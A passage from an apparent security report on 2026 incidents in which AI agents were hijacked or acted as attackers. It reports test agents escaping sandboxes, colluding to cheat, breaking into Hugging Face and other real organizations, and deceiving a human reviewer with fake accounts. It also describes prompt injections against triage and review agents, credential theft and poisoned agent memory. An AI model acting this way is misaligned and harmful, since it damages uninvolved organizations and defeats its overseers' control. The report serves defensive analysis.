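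An attacker can sometimes get work sent to its own agent without hijacking another agent. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different developers work together, each agent publishes a description of what it does. Qiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o and a Gemini model to choose between similar ticket-booking agents for 106 tasks. The models chose the agent with the more positive description about 98% of the time. The retailer can avoid this problem by keeping a list of approved agents and having ordinary software refuse all others.

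### The public agent in Google's repository

Many developers use Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) to build agents. Google keeps the Python version in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can report a problem or propose a change. In mid-2026, a triage agent read, labeled and commented on outsiders' proposals. More powerful agents also worked in the repository, but they started only when someone with a trusted account asked for them in a comment.

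Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, describes how he and the company Pillar Security found a way to get from the triage agent to a privileged agent. The triage agent posted its comments through an ordinary user account, adk-bot, which was a collaborator on the project. If a stranger could get the triage agent to post the right comment, the software would treat it as a collaborator's order and start the privileged agent. This makes the triage agent a confused deputy, and the only power it misuses is the trust attached to its account name.

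Lisichkin tested this in a replica of Google's setup. The model ignored his planted instructions until he made them look like a normal part of its job. The privileged agent then started and disclosed which tools it had. He calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. Google's flawed setup was in production, but the hand-off between agents happened only in the replica. Another researcher had already got the triage agent in the real repository to post text of their choosing, so the whole attack would probably have worked there.

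The privileged agent's access key let an attacker edit other people's comments, change labels and post approving reviews under a bot's name, but not change the project's code. Lisichkin showed in the replica that an attacker could use these powers to fake a complete record of a human asking for a review and the bot approving the change. A maintainer who believed the record might merge malicious code into a toolkit that other companies build on.

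Google strengthened the repository's protections and credited Pillar, but paid no reward. It objected that a maintainer still had to merge the change, and that its program doesn't reward attacks that depend on deceiving a person. Lisichkin himself says human review and Google's other protections kept the repository safe.

The objection is accurate, but it depends heavily on one person, the maintainer. The attack was designed to falsify the evidence the maintainer would use to decide, so it might succeed against someone who relied on the review, though it would probably fail against someone who read the code carefully. In his scenario, the attacker also first earns trust with genuine contributions. That takes a human a lot of work, but a capable coding agent could do it for many projects at once.

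A second route may not have needed a maintainer. The weekend after the first discovery, Google added an agent that analyzed outsiders' problem reports and another that wrote code to fix a problem when a collaborator asked. The analyzing agent also posted as adk-bot, so a stranger could again try to make it ask the fixing agent for code. The fixing agent ran on a machine that held a long-lived key for the adk-bot account and keys to Google's cloud services. Google had restricted which commands the agent could run, but Lisichkin found ways around the restriction that could expose the keys.

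It is unclear how much damage an attacker could have done with the keys, because outsiders can't see whether the adk-bot key could change the main code directly or what the cloud keys gave access to. Lisichkin reported the problem to Google instead of finding out, and Google has since mitigated it.

### One agent's credentials on Amazon's AgentCore

Lisichkin's attack used one agent to give another an order. On AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running AI agents in its AWS cloud, an attacker could use the first agent's credentials instead of giving an order. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this finding, which security researchers at Zenity Labs published on October 8, 2026.

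Every agent on AgentCore has a *role*, which is a set of permissions in its owner's Amazon account, and temporary credentials that let it use those permissions. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent on the platform, and a single chat message made it send its credentials to a server they controlled. The credentials worked outside Amazon's platform, so the researchers could use the role's permissions without the agent.

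What an attacker could do next depended on the role. According to Zenity, the default role covered all AgentCore agents in the same account and region (a geographic area of Amazon's cloud). With it, the researchers could download other agents' source code, read private conversations and retrieve stored keys for outside services. They could also call agents meant only for internal use.

Suppose the retailer also runs an agent that tells the public its opening hours, and leaves both this agent and the payment agent on the default role. That role lets a stranger who fools the opening-hours agent send requests straight to the payment agent, with no mail agent in between. The opening-hours agent would still look harmless in a list of what each agent can do, because it has no payment tool.

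The researchers could also write to other agents' long-term memory. They planted instructions there for an agent to fetch commands from an outside address before every answer and follow them. Stolen credentials expire within hours, but the planted instructions would keep working, and the agent's users would see no obvious change.

Unit 42 gave a similar warning about AgentCore's default permissions, in a report that SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* dates to April 8, 2026. The platform's starter toolkit automatically created roles that let any agent read and alter every other agent's memory. Unit 42 also warned that a compromised agent could download files belonging to unrelated programs across the account. According to SecureW2, Amazon answered that such roles "should never be used in a production system". Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* notes that Amazon's documentation now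 describes these roles as intended for development and testing, but that some organizations may have missed this when they deployed their agents.

Amazon was slow to narrow the default role's permissions. On December 25, 2025, Zenity reported that an agent could expose its credentials, and on January 12 it reported that the role's permissions were too broad. From February 14, newly deployed agents used a version of the credential service that made credentials harder to expose. Amazon closed the first report in April as merely informative, and on June 22 Zenity found the role's permissions unchanged. By September 29, Amazon had removed the role's permission to call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve stored secrets, and had narrowed other permissions.

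An Amazon spokesperson said that Zenity's research described "expected and documented behavior". Amazon has a point, since customers can write narrower roles and are responsible for what they deploy. But many customers will keep a default that works, and Amazon's changes suggest that the default role was broader than most agents needed. Anyone who set up agents before these changes should check their roles, whether or not the original problem counts as a vulnerability.

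### Shared accounts and generous defaults

Both cases depended on permissions that the public agent didn't need for its job. Google's triage agent had to comment and add labels, which didn't require collaborator status. Several agents also posted through the same account, so the software couldn't distinguish requests made by a trusted person from those an agent made after reading a stranger's text. On AgentCore, a default role meant to suit any agent gave each agent access to all the others.

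Neither case shows how common these flaws are. Lisichkin examined Google's repository because an automated search had flagged it as promising, and Zenity's researchers attacked an agent they had built with tools suited to the attack. It is unclear how many companies had a public agent with the default role and something valuable in the same account.

The researchers also stopped once they had shown that access was possible. A real attacker would have tried to use the keys, and might have done more harm or been noticed and stopped. Neither demonstration set off a chain of infections through a working fleet, so the laboratory success rates can't be combined with these cases to predict one.

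Humans designed both attacks, although Lisichkin used software to help find a target. A capable agent could search every public repository for the same arrangement, and an AI agent had already attacked several repositories in the hackerbot-claw campaign.

### Identity, isolation and memory

The most useful remedy for both problems is to give each agent a separate identity with narrow permissions. If Google's triage agent had used an account without collaborator status, its comment could not have started the privileged agents. Cornelißen points out that on AgentCore, a narrow role would have confined the damage to the agent the attacker fooled. These limits hold however persuasive the attacker is. Separate accounts also make it easier to tell which agent did what.

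Giving each agent a separate identity helps little if they all get the same broad permissions, and someone who has to set up a thousand agents will be tempted to copy one role for all of them. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Amazon and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, advise refusing every action that no rule explicitly allows. AgentCore's default role was still far from this in June. Software can also check permissions on a scale that staff can't. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* describes Greenlight, an Amazon system that uses automated reasoning to examine agents' access controls. Such a check could, for example, look for any path from a public agent to the payment key, but only if someone thinks to ask for it.

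*Short-lived credentials* limit how long an attacker can use a stolen credential. They would have helped in Google's case, where the adk-bot key was long-lived. They didn't prevent the AgentCore attack, where the credentials were already temporary. A program that makes one request per second can make 3,600 in an hour, which is plenty to copy a company's source code and alter its agents' memories. Short lifetimes are therefore less effective against a fast AI attacker than against a person. Credentials that work only from inside the agent's own environment would add some protection, but a hijacked agent could still misuse them.

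*Isolation* can mean separating the machines that agents run on or separating what the agents can reach. AgentCore already ran each agent in its own small virtual machine, and Zenity's researchers didn't need to break out of one. BeyondTrust, a company that sells access controls, warns that any code that reaches such a machine can read the role's credentials. The retailer would gain more by putting the payment agent in a separate Amazon account, since the default role that Zenity studied gave no access outside its own account.

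Shared services can weaken even that separation. Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes AgentCore's Gateway as a central registry of tools that an organization can share widely among its agents. If the opening-hours agent can call the payment tool through the registry, keeping the agents in separate accounts doesn't protect the money. The registry has to check each agent's permissions as strictly as the payment software would.

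*Authenticated requests* stop strangers from posing as an agent, but they would not have stopped the attack on Google's repository, because the comment that started the privileged agent came from adk-bot itself. Lisichkin recommends letting an agent start a more privileged one only with a control that a prompt injection can't forge. For example, GitHub could require a maintainer to confirm the request from a personal account that no agent can use.

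Another option is to attach a record of the original source to every request, much as CaMeL does for every value. The payment agent's software could then trace a request to a stranger's email and limit the request to that stranger's privileges. The retailer's software has to keep the record, because a hijacked mail agent could write that the request came from a manager.

The retailer can deny its agents permission to write to each other's memories, which would have blocked the method that Zenity's researchers used. A hijacked agent can still plant false entries in its own memory, because it has to write there to do its job. Ordinary software should record the time and source of each entry and keep earlier copies of the memory. After an attack, the retailer can then restore the memory from before the break-in as well as cancel the stolen credentials. If it only cancels the credentials, the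 planted instructions will still be there when the agent answers its next customer.

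## Incidents in which an AI agent was the attacker

People designed the demonstrations against Google and Amazon, and people robbed Binance. In 2026, AI agents also carried out real attacks, one of them probably on a person's orders and the others against their developers' wishes. They mostly broke into ordinary servers and accounts, but a few times they tried to take over other AI systems.

### A campaign against software projects

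Many projects on GitHub have an automated build system that tests and packages the code whenever someone proposes a change. On a public project, strangers can propose changes, and the build system often holds access tokens for the project. In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw searched for build systems that gave strangers' code too much access. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

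Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, lists seven targets, including projects from Microsoft, Datadog and Aqua Security. The number that the account broke into is uncertain. Sharma gives both four and six, and InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* gives five. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, could not confirm that the attacker's code ran at Microsoft.

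In these break-ins, the build systems used the project's own permissions to run a stranger's code, or to run a file name or branch name as a command. The break-ins did not involve fooling a model.

Trivy, Aqua Security's widely used vulnerability scanner, suffered the worst damage. The attacker stole an access token from Trivy's build system and was using it 19 minutes later. The token covered the whole organization, which allowed the attacker to make the project private, delete years of releases and publish a malicious code editor extension under Aqua Security's name. According to Cohen, all this took less than 45 minutes. A token limited to what the build step needed would probably have prevented most of the damage.

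### What held at Datadog

The attacker also got into the systems of Datadog, a monitoring company, but Datadog lost very little. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report that an AI reviewer that reads every proposed change flagged the first attempt within about half a minute. The alert did not stop the attack, and eighteen minutes later a second attempt ran the attacker's code in the build system and added a harmless change on a side branch.

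The attacker could go no further because Datadog enforces these rules on all its projects: nobody can change the main code without a review, few accounts can alter release tags, and automated jobs can't create or approve changes. The job the attacker took over also had no important secrets. Datadog fixed the flaw about 11 hours after the first attempt.

About two hours after the first attempt, the account filed two false bug reports with Datadog. They contained instructions for a narrow system, an agent running on Claude that assigns each report to a team. The agent was supposed to relabel every open report and add the attacker to a file listing the code's owners. The attacker evidently knew some of the warnings in the agent's prompt, because it told the agent to ignore them. The agent ignored the attacker's instructions both times.

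### The code reviewer that refused

The next day, the account tried something similar on the ambient-code project, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reviewed proposed changes. The attacker replaced a file that the reviewer reads as trusted guidance about the project. The new version contained instructions to make an unauthorized change and post a false approval. The reviewer, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused and warned the maintainers. Twelve minutes later, it refused a subtler version written to look like ordinary project policy.

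Sharma points out that the project had ignored Anthropic's advice by letting any GitHub user start the reviewer, in a job with permission to change code. But the project had also restricted the reviewer to a few commands for reading changes and commenting on them, so a fooled reviewer couldn't have changed any files. It could still have posted the false approval as a comment.

Cohen calls this refusal the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it happened, but this overlooks Datadog's bug-report agent. The two agents refused four times in total, which is only weak evidence that they resist hijacking. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that attackers given ten attempts hijacked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, 58.4% of the time. If attempts were independent, even that model would withstand four in a row about 70% of the time.

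Attackers did succeed against a similar agent that month. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, they put hostile instructions in the title of a bug report to Cline, which makes a coding assistant. Cline's Claude-based agent for sorting reports followed the instructions, and the attackers obtained a token for publishing software. They used it to release a version of Cline that installed another AI agent on about 4,000 developers' machines in eight hours. Cline's agent had broad permissions, whereas Datadog's could not have reached any sensitive secrets even if it had followed its attacker's instructions.

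### Coding assistants as the thieves

The malicious add-on from the Trivy attack targeted AI systems more directly. When a developer opened a project, it looked for five AI coding assistants on the machine and started any it found with their permission checks turned off. It then told the assistants to collect and send out passwords, keys and other credentials, presenting the task as a compliance investigation.

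This was an attempt at hijacking in the full sense, but it is unclear whether it worked. The add-on's second version told the assistants to put what they found in a new GitHub project under the developer's account. Cohen found no such public projects, so perhaps nobody installed that version in time.

An add-on running with a developer's privileges could have read many of those files without any AI. An assistant is more useful to an attacker because it can work out which of a stranger's files are valuable, and because its activity looks normal. Limits on outgoing connections would have stopped the attacks on the build systems, which all fetched code from the attacker's server, but few companies would block a developer's assistant from using GitHub. Companies could instead run these assistants in a sandbox that holds no long-lived keys, and use ordinary software to block any assistant from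 starting with its permission checks off.

### Whether a person directed hackerbot-claw

Robinson (2026) called the campaign autonomous in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an alert from the Open Source Security Foundation. Cohen writes in his summary that the agent very likely operated autonomously, but he concludes in his detailed assessment that a human operator was using a language model to carry out the work.

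The detailed assessment is more convincing. The account first changed one project 11 seconds after copying it, which points to automation. But someone also started its jobs by hand ten times, in sessions that fit working hours in the Americas. Half an hour after the Trivy theft, the account began updating its public profile much less often, as a cautious person might. The claim that it ran on Opus 4.5 comes only from the account itself.

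If Cohen's assessment is right, hackerbot-claw was probably doing what somebody wanted and wasn't misaligned. That made little difference to the defenders, because Datadog's rules did not depend on who was directing the agent.

### How OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had no such instructions. OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, using ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to exploit flaws in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. It ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet.

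According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. The sandboxes shared one service, a store of software packages, and the agents used it as a message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. Agents then exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet.

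The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test's data or solutions. On July 10, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents began uploading datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's data processing. The machines that processed these datasets first leaked secrets and later ran the agents' commands.

By July 13, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process datasets, and had copied four private code repositories. They went from running commands on one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026),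 written for the research organizations METR and Redwood Research.

OpenAI calls this behavior misaligned. It had told the agents to hack only the targets in the test. Its review found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded cheating. For example, one agent that had to recreate a hidden program got access to the original, copied it and earned a good score.

At Hugging Face, the agents took over servers and credentials rather than AI systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company verified that its published software was clean. It said this on July 16, while it was still assessing the damage and did not know whose agents they were. Many narrow systems run on models from Hugging Face, so tampering with those models could have affected companies that had no dealings with OpenAI.

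OpenAI lists the agents' messages to one another among the causes of the attack, because the messages drew other agents away from their assigned tasks. This was probably closer to collusion than to one agent hijacking another, since most of the agents on the message board seem to have been stuck on the same kind of problem and looking for the same help.

### Which of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's controls failed

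OpenAI's isolation depended too heavily on the package store. Many sandboxes used the same credential for it, and a flaw in the store gave the agents a way out.

Staff also had warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool noticed agents scanning the internal network, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On July 5, after the package store had failed, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they found and resumed the tests on July 7. The next day, agents began getting out through a different flaw.

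Some of Hugging Face's safeguards worked. One GPT-5.6 agent stole temporary credentials from a worker, but the credentials covered only that machine, and the system refused its requests for secrets elsewhere. Another agent used a stolen key to propose a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reached a release. These safeguards did not contain the attack as a whole, because other agents found credentials with wider access. The attack involved hundreds of agents that shared what they found, so a powerful key found by one could be used by the rest.

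### AI on the defenders' side

Hugging Face used a language model to sort security alerts, and detected the intrusion when several alerts turned out to be related. The company then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attackers had done, which credentials they had touched and which actions were decoys. This took hours instead of the days people would normally have needed.

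Hugging Face first tried leading models for this work through their developers' commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked the logs because they were full of real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

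That is good advice, but an attack log contains text that the attacker wrote, and a capable attacker could include instructions for the model that analyzes it. In the DeepMind experiment, GLM-5.3, a later model in the same series, resisted hardly any injected instructions. A model that reads such logs should therefore have no credentials and no way to change anything, and people should check its main conclusions against the log.

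To remove the attackers, Hugging Face closed the flaws in its data processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It began replacing other credentials as a precaution. Because the intrusion had spread over a weekend, the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. The matching credentials helped both companies realize they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts its models had created, and by July 25 it had stopped all use of the research model.

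OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers' coding agents use. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is encouraging for customers who run OpenAI's agents, but it does little for a company defending against someone else's agent, because the defender has no control over the attacker's safeguards.

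### Tests that were accidentally online

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three outside organizations. Each model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network and was told it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

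| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and copied data from it | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the main public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it | Decided that the internet was a simulation and continued |
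| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Took everything for a simulation, then stopped when it realized its mistake |

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the model continue. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its view, after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. In the reruns, the model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

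It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after failing to abort its task. A much wider search found no other cases as serious. Anthropic had told all four models to attack something, so they were partly following instructions, but they were careless about what they attacked.

None of the three incidents in the table involved hijacking a model. The techniques were mostly basic, such as guessing weak passwords and using pages that required no login, so ordinary security measures would have stopped much of this activity. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

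The malicious package took over one automated system that worked much like a narrow AI system. A security company runs a scanner that installs new Python packages and checks them for malware. When it installed Claude's package, the hidden code copied the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. The registry's security checks removed the package after about an hour. A scanner that installs potentially hostile software should not hold valuable credentials.

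Anthropic found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks. But one kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced it that the targets were simulated. Mythos 5 apparently wasn't trying to deceive the monitor. An operator that uses one model to check another should show the checker the other model's actions as well as its stated reasons.

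Meta's case seems to have had the same cause. According to a letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), the company disclosed on August 5 that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a hacking test and broken into an outside organization. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* reports that Irregular attributed the incident to the same test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed, and said the model did nothing sophisticated. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. It isn't known whether those systems included any AI, or whether Muse Spark understood that its target was real.

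Security experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* blamed the incidents up to early August on preventable weaknesses in the test environments. A properly isolated test would have protected the victims, but Anthropic's reruns show that its model was also at fault. An agent that attacks strangers whenever it finds an open connection is also dangerous outside tests.

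### An agent that tried to hijack a developer's assistant

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access to see what they could do under the conditions a human hacker would have. It too had the developers' filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations.

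Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These numbers are too small to establish how often either model would take such actions in other settings, especially since AISI had accidentally given some agents the wrong instructions.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to win the exercise by infecting a real developer's software. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the developer's email domain appeared in records inside the test environment, which misled the agent. It proposed a change containing malicious code to myNetwork, one of the developer's projects.

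The agent also tried to hijack an AI system. It hid instructions meant for the developer's own Claude Code assistant in a problem report on another of the developer's projects. AISI says the agent planted instructions where it thought automated AI systems might find and follow them. The attempt failed, but it is unclear whether the assistant resisted the instructions or never read them.

This incident comes closest to a misaligned agent taking over a narrower system for its own purposes. Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone or attack other AI systems, although AISI hadn't forbidden it either. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible by permitted means, but others misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI can't determine how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

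The malicious change failed because people reviewed it carefully. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the developer that it contained malware. The agent argued with Demir, altered the code to look harmless and used a second fake account to vouch for the first. Demir began to doubt himself, then ran the code in his own sandbox, asked Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed he had been right. The developer rejected the change.

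Google had argued that its repository was safe because a human had to approve every change, and in this case human review worked. But AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of its cases. An agent can create more fake reviewers with very little effort, while each one takes up more of a volunteer's time. A project could make fake reviewers less useful by having ordinary software ignore approvals from new accounts.

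AISI's monitoring caught the agent only when it sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the misbehavior had begun three days earlier. AISI plans to restrict its agents' internet access more tightly and to watch each test as it runs.

### Attacks during ordinary work

These test agents had all been told to hack something, but agents with innocent jobs may attack systems too. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes evidence from the nonprofit research lab Transluce that OpenAI's agents attacked several government and university websites while looking for ordinary data. The agents apparently did this because the public pages didn't contain what they needed. Transluce found signs of such activity as late as mid-September, a month after OpenAI had announced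 stricter controls.

By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The agents mostly targeted infrastructure, as they did at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) describes one case in which agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board to share tips for cheating on tests.

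*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's public list had 19 cases by October 16. In the latest, from October 6, a narrow model that OpenAI uses to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. OpenAI treats this as misalignment.

OpenAI says it has since cut off models' access to the live internet during training and testing. OpenAI discovered many of the cases months after they happened. In June, its agents broke into an Australian government agency that held Medicare data and gained write access to the agency's file servers. The government says OpenAI didn't tell it until September 10. An operator who learns of a break-in months later needs logs that go back at least to the break-in to find out which systems the agent reached and whether it left anything behind.
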